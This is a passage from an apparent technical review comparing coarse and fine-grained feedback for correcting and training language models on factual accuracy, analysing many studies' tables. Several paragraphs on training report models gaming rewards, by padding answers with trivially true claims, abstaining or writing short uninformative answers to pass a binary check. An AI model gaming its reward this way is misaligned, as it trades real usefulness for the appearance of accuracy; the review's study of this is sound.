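| English to German, 2023 (334) | 75.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
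| Long answers, ASQA (937) | 17.6 | 19.2 | 21.6 | 21.9 | 26.1 |
| Summaries (166) | 25.2 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.4 | 28.1 |

Feedback that located the errors gave the best result in every row. In translation, it beat the bare verdict by 0.4 to 1.2 points, but the bare verdict achieved 56% to 78% of the total gain over the draft. Bilingual raters who compared the two on the 2022 German texts preferred the version made with located errors in 34% of cases and the version made with the bare verdict in 18%, and had no preference in the rest. A follow-up on translation, *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (2024), found that both generic and fine-grained feedback did better than a bare score.

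In the full German test of 2022, a coarse verdict helped by identifying which translations to leave alone. Asking the model to improve all 2,037 translations lowered the average score from 83.1 to 78.9. Scores hardly changed for the 465 translations with detected errors, so nearly all the damage was to translations in which the detector had found no errors. Rewriting only the flagged translations with a bare verdict raised the average to 83.3, about 4.4 points higher than rewriting all of them, and giving the locations of the errors raised it to 83.5.

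In a further test on about 10,600 Chinese-to-English translations by other systems, adding only the location of the errors to the bare verdict raised the score by 0.7 points. Adding their type and severity raised it further. The detector and refiner stayed the same, so this is good evidence that location helps by itself.

The detector's error locations were far from exact. Only 28% to 30% of the characters it marked were in errors that human annotators had marked, and it found 21% to 31% of the characters in those errors. Yet feedback written by human annotators produced translations that scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than the detector's feedback did. Inexact locations may matter less in translation than when a refiner corrects a long answer from memory, because the texts are short and the refiner can consult the original sentence.

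The larger gain on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, has a different explanation. The feedback there quotes information that the answer left out. In one example, it quotes a sentence from the source saying that *Drag Me to Hell* won an award for best horror film. A refiner that copies this sentence into the answer is likely to raise ROUGE-L even if the rest of the answer doesn't improve. Neither the score nor the bare verdict contains the missing text, so this comparison changes both the unit of the feedback and how specific it is.

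### Suspect sentences and suspect facts

Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, compared two units on biographies that GPT-3 had written. Their detector uses no outside evidence. It relies on the tendency of a model to repeat what it knows and to vary what it makes up:

1. Llama 3.1 70B splits the biography into facts, each written as a triple.
2. The detector takes 20 other responses to the same request.
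3. Llama judges whether each of these responses supports each fact.
4. The fact's score is the share of responses that do not support it, so 0 means that all of them do and 1 that none does.

The rival detector, SelfCheckGPT, makes the same kind of comparison for whole sentences. A sentence in one biography says that the Bosnian footballer Kenan Hasagić was born in 1988 and plays as a midfielder, but he is a goalkeeper born in 1980. SelfCheckGPT gives the sentence the worst possible score, which flags the true parts along with the false ones. FactSelfCheck gives 1.00 to the birth date, 0.55 to the position, 0.20 to the occupation and 0.00 to the nationality. At the researchers' threshold of 0.3, it correctly flags the first two and passes the others.

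GPT-4o then corrected the biographies from memory, with or without a list of suspect parts. It also judged each corrected sentence against the person's Wikipedia biography.

| List given to GPT-4o | Factual sentences | Non-factual sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 74% | 4% |
| Suspect sentences | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Suspect facts | 31% | 64% | 5% |

Sawczyn and colleagues report these results as increases in factual content of 10.6% with sentences and 35.5% with facts. These increases are relative, and the absolute gains are about two and eight percentage points. If the test covered all 1,908 sentences and they were independent, a difference of up to about three points could be due to chance. The gain from the list of sentences may therefore be noise, but the advantage of facts over sentences probably is not.

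The two lists differed in both detector and unit. The published counts are enough to calculate each detector's error rate on single facts. For SelfCheckGPT, a fact's score is the average score of the sentences that contain it.

| Detector | False facts flagged | True facts flagged | All facts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactSelfCheck | 95% | 47% | 79% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 95% | 68% | 86% |

The detectors found false facts equally often, but SelfCheckGPT raised many more false alarms. Much of this difference may come from the unit each detector judges rather than from a flaw in the comparison. SelfCheckGPT is slightly better than FactSelfCheck at finding faulty sentences, scoring 93.6 against 92.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall. As the argument for smaller units predicts, it does worse on facts, because its verdict on a sentence also covers the true facts in it.

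The researchers also chose each detector's threshold on the test data, which may have favored one of them. They could have made a fairer comparison by flagging every sentence that contains a suspect fact, since their system already turns scores for facts into scores for sentences. By the paper's formulas, the finer method, FactSelfCheck, needs about 470 model calls for a typical biography, while SelfCheckGPT needs about 160.

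The biographies are a poor guide to current drafts because human annotators had marked only 27% of the original sentences as accurate. Even the best corrected version, at 31%, may be little better than the draft, though the comparison is rough because people judged the drafts and GPT-4o judged the corrections. The list included four facts in five, so it gave GPT-4o little information about where the errors were, and GPT-4o had no evidence to draw the correct details from. A list of two suspect facts in an otherwise accurate answer might help much more, but a detector that flags nearly half of all true facts could not produce one.

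### Detecting errors before explaining them

Detect, Critique, Refine is a method for correcting summaries of a document, which *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* introduced. It has three steps:

1. The small verifier MiniCheck compares each sentence of the summary with the document.
2. For each flagged sentence, a critic quotes the faulty words, explains the error and suggests a fix.
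3. The refiner rewrites the summary using the document and all the comments.

The researchers compared this method with three simpler ones. The first gives the refiner only a general instruction to remove inconsistencies. The second gives the same kind of instruction, but only for summaries in which MiniCheck has flagged a sentence. The third uses no detector; the critic comments on every sentence and can answer "no error".

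The table shows the average change in consistency, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5. The first number in each cell is for short summaries of interviews, and the second is for longer summaries from UltraChat, a collection of conversations with a chatbot.

| Critic and refiner | General instruction | Detector and general instruction | Critique of every sentence | Detector and critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
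| Llama 2 7B, trained for the task | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.01 | −0.04 / 0.02 | 0.15 / −0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained for the task | 0.20 / 0.08 | 0.19 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.33 / 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | 0.22 / 0.08 | 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.49 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.21 |

The full method helped Llama 3 most on the short summaries. On the longer ones, it had no advantage in the ratings with any of the three models. In head-to-head comparisons with the draft, Llama 3's refined version won 14% of the time and lost 4%, but Llama 2's won 7% and lost 9%.

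GPT-4 did about as well when it criticised every sentence without a detector. Both methods give feedback sentence by sentence, so this comparison tests whether a separate detector helps and provides little evidence about the effect of unit size.

The small models needed the detector because, without it, their critics answered "no error" for 99% of the sentences in which people had identified an error. When MiniCheck chose the sentences, the same kind of critic described the right error in 58% of cases. The 99% figure is partly a result of training the critics on equal numbers of faulty and faultless sentences, which taught them that "no error" was the easy answer. GPT-4, which had no such training, found the right error in 76% of cases alone but only 61% with the detector, because MiniCheck failed to flag many of the faulty sentences.

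MiniCheck's error rates explain this. It found 64% of the inconsistent sentences in the interview summaries, and only 54% of the sentences it flagged were inconsistent. The critic's prompt then asked it to explain the error and did not offer "no error" as an answer. In a sample of 50 comments per model, GPT-4 still proposed no change in 20%, but the two Llama critics did so in only 2% and 4%. If MiniCheck was as imprecise in that sample, the Llama critics must often have invented errors in correct sentences.

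The detector did protect good summaries from unnecessary editing. About 57% of the interview summaries had no errors before refinement. GPT-4 left 51% unchanged with the detector but only 8% without it. The extra edits seem to have done little harm, since GPT-4 rated the refined version below the draft in only 1% to 2% of cases with or without the detector.

The two methods that use the detector offer the most relevant comparison of coarse and fine feedback, since both leave a summary alone unless MiniCheck flags a sentence. With GPT-4, adding critiques to the detector raised the gain from 0.47 to 0.53 on the short summaries and lowered it from 0.27 to 0.21 on the long ones. The critiques had a much larger advantage on MiniCheck's own scores, where the share of fully consistent long summaries rose by 22.8 percentage points with critiques and 5.5 with the general instruction. But the critiques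 addressed exactly the sentences that MiniCheck had flagged, so a refiner that followed them was likely to improve MiniCheck's scores even where the flag was wrong. Deletion may also have raised the scores, because the edited long summaries shrank from about 235 words to 202.

Another experiment kept the unit of feedback fixed and changed only what the comments contained. The critic either just quoted the faulty words or also explained the error and suggested a fix. With an ordinary Llama 3 8B as refiner, the full comments raised consistency by 0.39 on the short summaries and 0.19 on the long ones, while quotes alone raised it by 0.19 and 0.04. This difference matters for Fine-Refine, whose labels show only which claims failed.

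The refiners followed most of the feedback. In 50 examples per model, GPT-4 carried out 92% of the points, the trained Llama 3 96% and the trained Llama 2 69%. These rates are much higher than the results on resistance to feedback might suggest, probably because each comment contained a proposed correction that the refiner could check against the document. But because so many comments were false alarms, a refiner that follows almost all of them also makes unnecessary changes.

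### Feedback on what is missing

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) studied missing information, a fault that checking an answer's claims separately cannot find. They first built HaluQuestQA, which contains 698 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with one answer from a person and one from GPT-4. Experts in seven fields marked about 1,800 passages for false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant text, missing information and unhelpful references or examples. Most answers did well on factual accuracy and relevance but poorly on completeness, so the researchers trained a critic to detect only missing information.

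The critic, based on Llama 2 13B, labels each sentence complete or incomplete and gives reasons. It sometimes invented web references, so the system samples 20 critiques and selects the one that agrees most with the others. This cut the share of test cases with invented references from 20% to about 10%. A refiner then rewrites the answer using the chosen critique, a method that Sachdeva and colleagues call Error-Informed Refinement.

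They compared it with two coarse alternatives: a bare request to improve the answer and a generic comment asking for a more complete and accurate one. The table shows the share of answers in which TIGERScore, a model trained to find errors, still found at least one, so lower is better.

| Refiner and dataset | Request to improve | Generic comment | Fine-grained feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, ELI5 | 10.05% | 6.06% | 3.81% |
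| Llama 2 13B, ASQA | 20.85% | 18.67% | 16.63% |
| Llama 2 13B, HaluQuestQA | 1.31% | 1.31% | 0.65% |
| Llama 3 8B, ELI5 | 3.05% | 2.70% | 0.99% |
| Llama 3 8B, ASQA | 30.09% | 20.92% | 10.16% |
| Llama 3 8B, HaluQuestQA | 2.61% | 0.00% | 1.30% |
| Mistral 7B, ELI5 | 3.22% | 3.81% | 3.02% |
| Mistral 7B, ASQA | 13.53% | 15.85% | 10.72% |
| Mistral 7B, HaluQuestQA | 1.30% | 1.96% | 4.57% |

With all three refiners, fine-grained feedback did best on both ELI5, another set of questions from the same forum, and ASQA. With Mistral on ELI5, its margin over a simple request to improve was only 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

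The HaluQuestQA experiment is too small to support any conclusion. About 51 of its 509 usable answers, a tenth, were for testing, and each figure is an average over three runs, or about 153 refined answers. With Llama 2, fine-grained feedback left 0.65% of answers faulty and the generic comment left 1.31%, which correspond to one answer and two. Feedback from the human experts left 2.61%, or four answers. Across all three refiners, fine-grained feedback left about ten faulty answers and the generic comment about five.

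The feedback was also less fine-grained than it looks. When an expert had marked a whole answer as incomplete, the researchers attached the same label and explanation to every sentence in it, so the critic learned partly from comments on whole responses. The critic was also poor at locating problems. It picked the same sentence as the expert in 37% of cases, a neighbouring one in 24% and an unrelated one in 39%.

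Locating an omission poorly may not matter much here, because the refiner can add the missing information anywhere in the text. If a comparison of mortgages and cash purchases omits the drawbacks of borrowing, a comment pointing this out is useful whichever sentence it is attached to. The gains on ELI5 and ASQA probably came from the critique specifying what was missing, which the generic comment did not do. They are therefore better evidence for making feedback specific than for attaching it to small units of text.

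The results also don't show that the answers became more accurate. Adding details can add false claims, and TIGERScore rates an answer without a reference text. The study's human raters preferred the refined answers to the originals in about 84% of comparisons, but they never compared them with answers refined using the generic comment.

### Critics for numbers, names and topic

Xu, Zhang and Deng's system MisMitiFact, described in *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (2025), writes replies to false claims using a supplied set of evidence. Three small critics then check each reply, one for its numbers, one for its names and one for its topic.

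One example concerns a claim that 122,000 people in Australia are sleeping rough. The first reply says, among other things, that 66% of people experiencing homelessness are men. According to the evidence, men make up 66% of people sleeping rough but 57% of all homeless people. In one short sentence, the critic says that 66 is wrong and that the correct number is 57.

The researchers produced the training data without human critics. They took explanations from fact-checking articles, replaced a correct number or name with another one from the same evidence, and paired each altered text with the matching correction. A language model wrote the off-topic examples.

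In the main test, Llama 2 and Vicuna, both from 2023, wrote and rewrote the replies. The comparison with Self-Refine covers 100 claims about public health from PUBHEALTH and 100 claims about COVID-19 vaccines from a second dataset. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of FActScore and ratings for numbers, names, faithfulness to the evidence and how well the reply refutes the claim. The table also gives FActScore separately in brackets.

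| Dataset and model | Self-Refine | All three critics | Topic critic only | Number and name critics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH, Vicuna | 0.784 (0.752) | 0.838 (0.733) | 0.827 (0.756) | 0.798 (0.750) |
| PUBHEALTH, Llama 2 | 0.827 (0.744) | 0.810 (0.705) | 0.813 (0.708) | 0.788 (0.626) |
| COVID-19, Vicuna | 0.828 (0.777) | 0.840 (0.771) | 0.836 (0.774) | 0.816 (0.770) |
| COVID-19, Llama 2 | 0.806 (0.697) | 0.804 (0.686) | 0.802 (0.674) | 0.800 (0.707) |

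The three critics beat Self-Refine overall with Vicuna and lost to it with Llama 2. On FActScore, the measure closest to correcting facts, Self-Refine did slightly better in all four tests. Xu and colleagues suggest that a language model judge may favor text refined by such a model. That is possible, but the same judge also produced the other scores. MisMitiFact's largest advantage, on PUBHEALTH with Vicuna, came mainly from numerical accuracy, for which one of its critics was specially trained.

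The topic critic is coarse by the definition used here, because it judges whether the reply as a whole addresses the claim. The last two columns show that removing it lowered the overall score in every row, by up to 0.04. Removing the two critics that check details lowered the score by at most 0.011 and once raised it slightly. The coarse verdict thus contributed more than the fine ones, although with 100 claims per dataset, most of these differences could be due to chance.

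Correction may have added little on PUBHEALTH. Another system, which writes replies from the same evidence without a round of criticism, scored 0.844 with Vicuna and 0.813 with Llama 2, slightly above MisMitiFact. The evidence for the small critics is stronger on speed. They produce 0.925 critiques per second, compared with 0.165 for Self-Refine, because each critic has about a ninth as many parameters and writes much shorter comments. If each critic's comment was counted as a separate critique, the speedup per reply is closer to twofold than the reported 5.6-fold.

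### Newer models and other tasks

The refiners in all five studies date from 2024 or earlier. More recent comparisons mostly concern images, programs and other tasks where a mistake is easier to define than in a long factual answer.

*HalluScope* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 model that answers questions about images, and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. The feedback was a general warning that the answer might be wrong, a list of the faulty phrases with instructions for correcting them, or the same kind of list with the type of each error added. Accuracy improved more as the feedback became more detailed. The general warning made Qwen's answers worse, raising its hallucination score from 54.2 to 64.4. Because the warning did not use the detector's output, this result is evidence against blind rewriting, but weaker evidence about the effect of a correct verdict on the whole answer.

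*Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) kept the refinement step the same and changed how the feedback was made. When the model criticised a whole image caption while looking at the image and caption together, its revisions mentioned more objects that were not in the image. Splitting the caption into facts before judging it brought the rate of these errors back to the level of the original model. On this measure, finer feedback was therefore better than coarse feedback but no better than leaving the captions alone. The captions improved only when the system also ranked the facts by risk.

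The clearest recent evidence that locating the fault helps comes from programming. *FLARE* (2026) compared two versions of feedback on faulty programs. Both included the result of running the program, and one also pointed to the line most likely to contain the fault. With the smaller of two search budgets, adding the line raised the share of solved problems from 50.3% to 54.9% on one benchmark and from 53.8% to 58.5% on another. With the larger budget, the gains were 6.9 and 10.2 percentage points. The suspicious line alone did about as well as the run result alone on the first benchmark and slightly worse on the second, so the refiner benefited from having both the likely location of the fault and its effect.

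*GraphInstruct* found a smaller benefit from finer feedback. Compared with a bare verdict, naming the kind of constraint that the network had violated raised the quality score by only 0.008, and giving the exact violation raised it by another 0.008. However, a network that breaks a stated rule is easier to diagnose than a biography with a wrong date, because the model can recheck the rule on its own.

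The staged test of Gemini 2.5 Pro by Lee and colleagues is still more informative about a strong recent model than any of these experiments, although its criteria can reveal part of the answer. A direct test on current models would use long answers with few errors, and count both the false claims that the refiner repairs and the true claims that it breaks.

### The five studies side by side

| Study and refiners | What differed | Main result | Does unit size alone explain it? |
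|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMRefine*: PaLM 2 | A verdict, a score or located errors, all from one detector | Located errors beat a bare verdict by 0.4 to 1.2 points in translation | Partly; location helped by itself, but other details helped too |
| Sawczyn and colleagues: GPT-4o | No list, suspect sentences or suspect facts | 23%, 25% and 31% factual sentences | Possibly, but the lists came from different detectors |
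| *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*: Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-4 | Separate detection, and critiques of sentences | Helped Llama 3 on short summaries; little difference for GPT-4 | No; the main rival also criticised each sentence |
| Sachdeva and colleagues: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | A generic comment or reasons why sentences were incomplete | With Llama 2, 6.06% and 3.81% faulty answers on ELI5; no clear difference on HaluQuestQA | No; the finer feedback also named what was missing |
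| Xu and colleagues: Llama 2, Vicuna | Free-form self-criticism or three specialised critics | Mixed overall; lower FActScore in all four tests | No; the critics differed, and one judged the whole reply |

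## The same argument in training

Developers also use feedback to train models, and this feedback is often one judgement on a mixed response. The dispute over coarse and fine feedback therefore arises in training too.

### How preference training treats a mixed response

One common method is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. It learns from pairs of responses to the same request x, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before training began. For any response y, let

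u(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

This number is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. DPO minimises the loss

L = −log σ(β[u(y⁺) − u(y⁻)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the gap between u(y⁺) and u(y⁻) grows.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, show what this does to mixed responses. A model writes its text in order, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the sentences before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

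u(y) = u(s₁) + u(s₂) + … + u(s_N)

This sum does not depend on whether each sentence is true. The slope of the loss has the same size for every sentence in the pair, β/2 at the start of training. DPO therefore pushes up the probability of every sentence in the preferred response, including the false ones, and pushes down the probability of every sentence in the rejected response, including the true ones.

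Mask-DPO leaves those misdirected pushes out. Let M⁺ be the sum of u(s) over only the true sentences in the preferred response, and M⁻ the sum over only the false sentences in the rejected one. The loss becomes

L = −log σ(β[M⁺ − M⁻])

Suppose a model writes two short responses about Marie Curie. The first has two true sentences out of three and the second has one, so the first is preferred. The last column gives invented values of u after some training with DPO.

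| Response | Sentence | True? | DPO | Mask-DPO | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Curie was born in Warsaw. | Yes | Up | Up | +0.2 |
| Preferred | She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | Yes | Up | Up | +0.1 |
| Preferred | She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. | No | Up | Ignored | +0.5 |
| Rejected | Curie was born in Kraków. | No | Down | Down | −0.1 |
| Rejected | She discovered polonium. | Yes | Down | Ignored | −0.6 |
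| Rejected | She died in 1944. | No | Down | Down | −0.2 |

DPO computes a gap of 0.8 − (−0.9) = 1.7, and its loss falls as this gap grows. But 1.1 of the gap comes from making the wrong chemistry date more likely and the true sentence about polonium less likely. Mask-DPO leaves out both sentences, so its gap is only 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6.

The mask doesn't correct the chemistry date, because ignoring a false sentence leaves its probability roughly unchanged. The same problem remains within sentences that mix true and false facts, because the mask can only mark each sentence as wholly true or wholly false.

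### What the mask added

To build the pairs, Gu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write several responses to each of about 8,000 questions. ANAH-v2, a model that detects hallucinations, marked each sentence as correct or incorrect. For each question, the response with the highest share of correct sentences became the preferred one, and the response with the lowest share became the rejected one. The test used 177 questions on other topics, and biographies of 183 people.

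In the table, ANAH-v2 counts correct sentences and FActScore counts correct facts. FactTune is an earlier method that trains the same model with ordinary DPO but uses FActScore to choose the pairs.

| Model | Test questions, ANAH-v2 | Test questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore | Correct and incorrect facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.19% | 19.43% | 30.29% | 16.83 and 31.57 |
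| With FactTune | 56.83% | 22.67% | 37.97% | 15.93 and 23.97 |
| With DPO, no mask | 68.44% | 23.43% | not reported | not reported |
| With Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% | 39.39% | 12.16 and 15.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.44% | 21.92% | 40.47% | 23.58 and 31.59 |

The mask added 9.1 points as measured by ANAH-v2 and 2.1 points as measured by FActScore. The smaller figure is safer to rely on because ANAH-v2 was also used to select the training pairs. On both measures, ordinary DPO produced about two thirds of the total gain, so the ambiguous signal made training less effective but still improved the model.

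The sentence counts fit Gu and colleagues' explanation. The original model wrote 461 correct sentences across the test questions. DPO without the mask lowered that to 447, as expected if it penalised true sentences in rejected responses, and Mask-DPO raised it to 548.

On biographies, however, the model trained with Mask-DPO gave 28% fewer correct facts than before training and 52% fewer incorrect ones, so its factual precision rose. Its precision is close to that of the much larger Llama model, but its biographies contain about half as many correct facts. FactTune came within 1.4 points of Mask-DPO's precision and lost hardly any correct facts. Gu and colleagues don't report biography results for DPO without the mask, so the mask may not have caused the loss of correct facts.

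Other choices mattered at least as much as the mask. FactTune and the unmasked version both use ordinary DPO, but they differ by 11.6 points on ANAH-v2's count, and Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to the model that judged the training responses. When they took the responses from a model other than Llama, the score fell from 77.53% to 59.43%. When they gave Llama a reference document for the preferred responses only, it fell to 39.43%, below the untrained model.

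Selecting whole responses can also match the training. ANAH-v2 picked the most accurate of 16 responses from the untrained model, and these averaged 73.4%. Single responses from the trained model averaged 70.7% under the same sampling settings. The comparison favors selection because the same detector picked and graded the responses, but it shows that one score per response can help a lot when a system has several to choose from.

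### Rewards for answers, sentences and claims

Reinforcement learning does not need pairs. The model writes a response, a judge gives it a reward, and training makes text that earns a high reward more likely. A developer can give the whole reward at the end of the response or spread it over the text.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, compare these options more cleanly than any of the refinement experiments do. Their method, RLFH, has the model split its own response into claims, check each against Wikipedia and rate how informative it is. True claims earn a positive reward, and false or unverifiable ones earn a negative one. The program places each reward on the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the text that expresses the claim. Unlike Mask-DPO, RLFH trains the model to avoid a false claim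 even when it appears in a good response.

The coarser versions used the same verifier and checks and changed only the location of the reward. The program either placed the feedback at the end of each sentence or added it all up into one number for the response. The average FActScore over two sets of questions and a set of biographies rose with each step towards smaller units. For Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 0.638 without training to 0.651 with response-level rewards, 0.655 with sentence-level rewards and 0.668 with claim-level rewards. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 0.639, 0.647, 0.669 and 0.686.

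Part of Qwen's improvement came from answering less. It originally wrote a biography for 73% of the names, with 20.9 correct facts per biography. These figures fell to 65% and 20.2 with rewards for whole responses, and to 59% and 17.5 with rewards for individual claims.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, train on both whole responses and single sentences. They start with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response instead of a pair of responses. They add a second loss that uses a label for each sentence, and a sentence counts as good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. After one round of training, a small Gemma model scored 77.10 on F1@100 (F1@K with K = 100), compared with 73.12 without the sentence loss. The added loss sometimes made training unstable.

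Training made the answers of FactAlign's model longer and those of Mask-DPO's model shorter. After three rounds, FactAlign's model made 135 claims per answer, up from 67, and its precision rose slightly, from 77.4% to 79.6%. FactAlign labelled a response as good according to its F1@100, which penalises short answers, while Mask-DPO ranked responses by precision alone. Whether fine-grained training shortens answers therefore depends on what else the developer rewards.

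Cai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FoRAG*, distinguish the unit that a judge labels from the unit that the reward model scores. The judge can label the answer, the sentence or the claim. The reward model is a second network that learns to predict the judge's labels and supplies the rewards during training. It can score a whole segment at once, or score each token and combine the token scores into a score for the segment.

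The table shows the share of a Llama-2-7B model's answers that were consistent with the retrieved web pages. Before this training, the model scored 65.8% in Chinese and 79.8% in English. When the judge labelled claims, the program combined the labels into one score per sentence.

| Unit the judge labels | Chinese, scores per segment | Chinese, scores per token | English, scores per segment | English, scores per token |
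|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 75.6% | 72.4% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| Sentence | 80.7% | 78.1% | 87.9% | 86.0% |
| Claim | 82.2% | 78.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% |

Labelling sentences instead of whole answers improved results by 3 to 5 points. Labelling claims instead of sentences added only another 1.1 to 1.5 points, or three answers in the English test and six in the Chinese one, which could be chance. Scoring each token did worse in every row of the table. Cai and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted. No judge had labelled the tokens, so the network had to estimate how much each one contributed. RLFH avoids this problem because it bases token rewards on verdicts about whole claims.

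The four studies show a common pattern when the gain from coarse feedback is expressed as a share of the gain from the finest version:

| Study and measure | Before | Coarse feedback | Finest feedback | Share of the gain from coarse feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, ANAH-v2 | 49.2 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 68% |
| Gu and colleagues, FActScore | 19.4 | 23.4 | 25.6 | 65% |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen | 63.8 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 43% |
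| Wen and colleagues, Llama | 63.9 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 17% |
| Huang and Chen, F1@100 | 61.7 | 73.1 | 77.1 | 74% |
| Cai and colleagues, Chinese | 65.8 | 75.6 | 82.2 | 60% |
| Cai and colleagues, English | 79.8 | 84.9 | 89.0 | 56% |

Coarse feedback improved the model every time, and finer feedback improved it further. In Huang and Chen's results, the share of the improvement attributed to coarse feedback is probably too high, because their coarse version also trained on general preference data, which raised the score by itself. All the trained models have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

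### The case for one verdict per response

A later experiment points the other way. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a different group from the makers of Fine-Refine, train models with a reward that has only two values. They call it Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR:

1. The researchers select real user requests that call for facts and store up to ten web pages for each.
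2. The model writes eight responses to a request.
3. For each response, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole response with the passages and looks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.
5. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average of the eight and less likely if it is below. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

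The size of the push in step 5 is the reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight responses pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing response gets a push of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. A failing response with nineteen true claims and one false one gets the same −0.58 on every word, which is the problem that smaller units are meant to avoid. The verifier also outputs an explanation of the contradiction it found, but the training discards it.

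The main alternative reward was VeriScore, the share of claims that the evidence supports. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The first three numeric columns are error rates, so lower is better. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers Qwen3-8B's answers to a reference model's, so higher is better.

| Training | False claims, biographies | False claims, WildHallucinations | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
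|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR made the model more accurate without making its answers less useful, while VeriScore's reward lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. The binary reward's lead on long answers was larger with the smaller Qwen3-4B. It reduced the average rate of false claims from 66.2% to 37.7%, while VeriScore's reward reduced it to 46.9%.

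Claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the precision did not come from indiscriminate deletion. Mask-DPO, which uses a finer signal, reduced the number of correct facts by more than a quarter. The two studies used different models and verifiers, so their results are not directly comparable, but they are evidence against the idea that a coarse penalty must remove true content.

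Chen, Asai and colleagues say that the binary reward gives a "cleaner, less noisy training signal". By noise they mean a score that is often wrong, not one that fails to show where the errors are. They have three reasons:

- A graded score pays for padding. If six of eight claims are true, the score is 75%, and adding four trivially true claims raises it to 83%. Models trained on VeriScore did drift towards vague, high-level statements. Under the binary rule, padding can't rescue a response that contains an error.
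- Each stage of a graded score adds mistakes of its own. When the search returns irrelevant passages, VeriScore marks true claims as unsupported, and responses rise or fall by luck. The binary verifier finds no contradiction in any of them, so all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that request.
- A verifier that rates responses from 0 to 10 tends to favor certain styles, and the model learns the style.

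Dividing by the standard deviation in step 5 may make the second and third problems worse. If eight responses score between 0.80 and 0.84 because of small verifier errors, the division makes those differences count as much as real ones. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in training models to reason. Rewards for the final outcome are reliable but sparse, while models that score each step give more detail but can be biased and easy to game.

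However, neither reward in this comparison identifies the false claims, which is what matters for correction. VeriScore checks claims separately but then combines the verdicts into one number for the whole response. The experiment shows that the share of supported claims can be a worse summary than a strict pass or fail, but it doesn't test rewards for individual claims, like those in RLFH.

The comparison also changed several things at once. Binary RAR checks for contradictions, while VeriScore checks for support, and Binary RAR reads the response as a whole. The VeriScore run stopped after 1,000 steps instead of about 2,000 because the model's general abilities were getting worse. To separate these factors, Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three other rewards: 1 whenever more than half the claims had support, the share of claims without a contradiction, and a rating from 0 to 10 by the verifier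 that reads whole responses. All three made the answers less useful. Chen, Asai and colleagues did not test checking each claim separately and giving a reward of 1 only if none is contradicted. That test would show whether reading the whole response matters, or only the strict rule.

The lead on short answers is weak evidence about mixed responses, because a short answer makes only one claim. The lead probably arises because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so receives the full reward. After training, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, which covers people and things of varying fame, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

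The same feature lets a model pass more often by making fewer claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 10 raises its chance of passing from 36% to 60%. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers.

Very long answers rarely pass a strict verdict. At the same accuracy, an answer with 100 claims passes only 0.6% of the time, so about 95% of groups of eight would contain no passing answer. All eight rewards in such a group would be 0, and the model would learn nothing about facts, even if some answers were much better than others. A strict verdict on the whole response therefore works best when a fair share of responses can pass.

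### Why many samples can resolve what one cannot

Coarse feedback works better in training than the argument about refinement would suggest because training sees many responses that combine claims in different ways. Suppose three responses make these claims and get these verdicts:

| Response | Claims | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Fail |
| 2 | A and C | Fail |
| 3 | B and C | Pass |

The third verdict shows that B and C are true, so A must be the false claim. No single verdict is enough to identify it. A refiner with only the first response and its verdict can't tell whether A, B or both are false.

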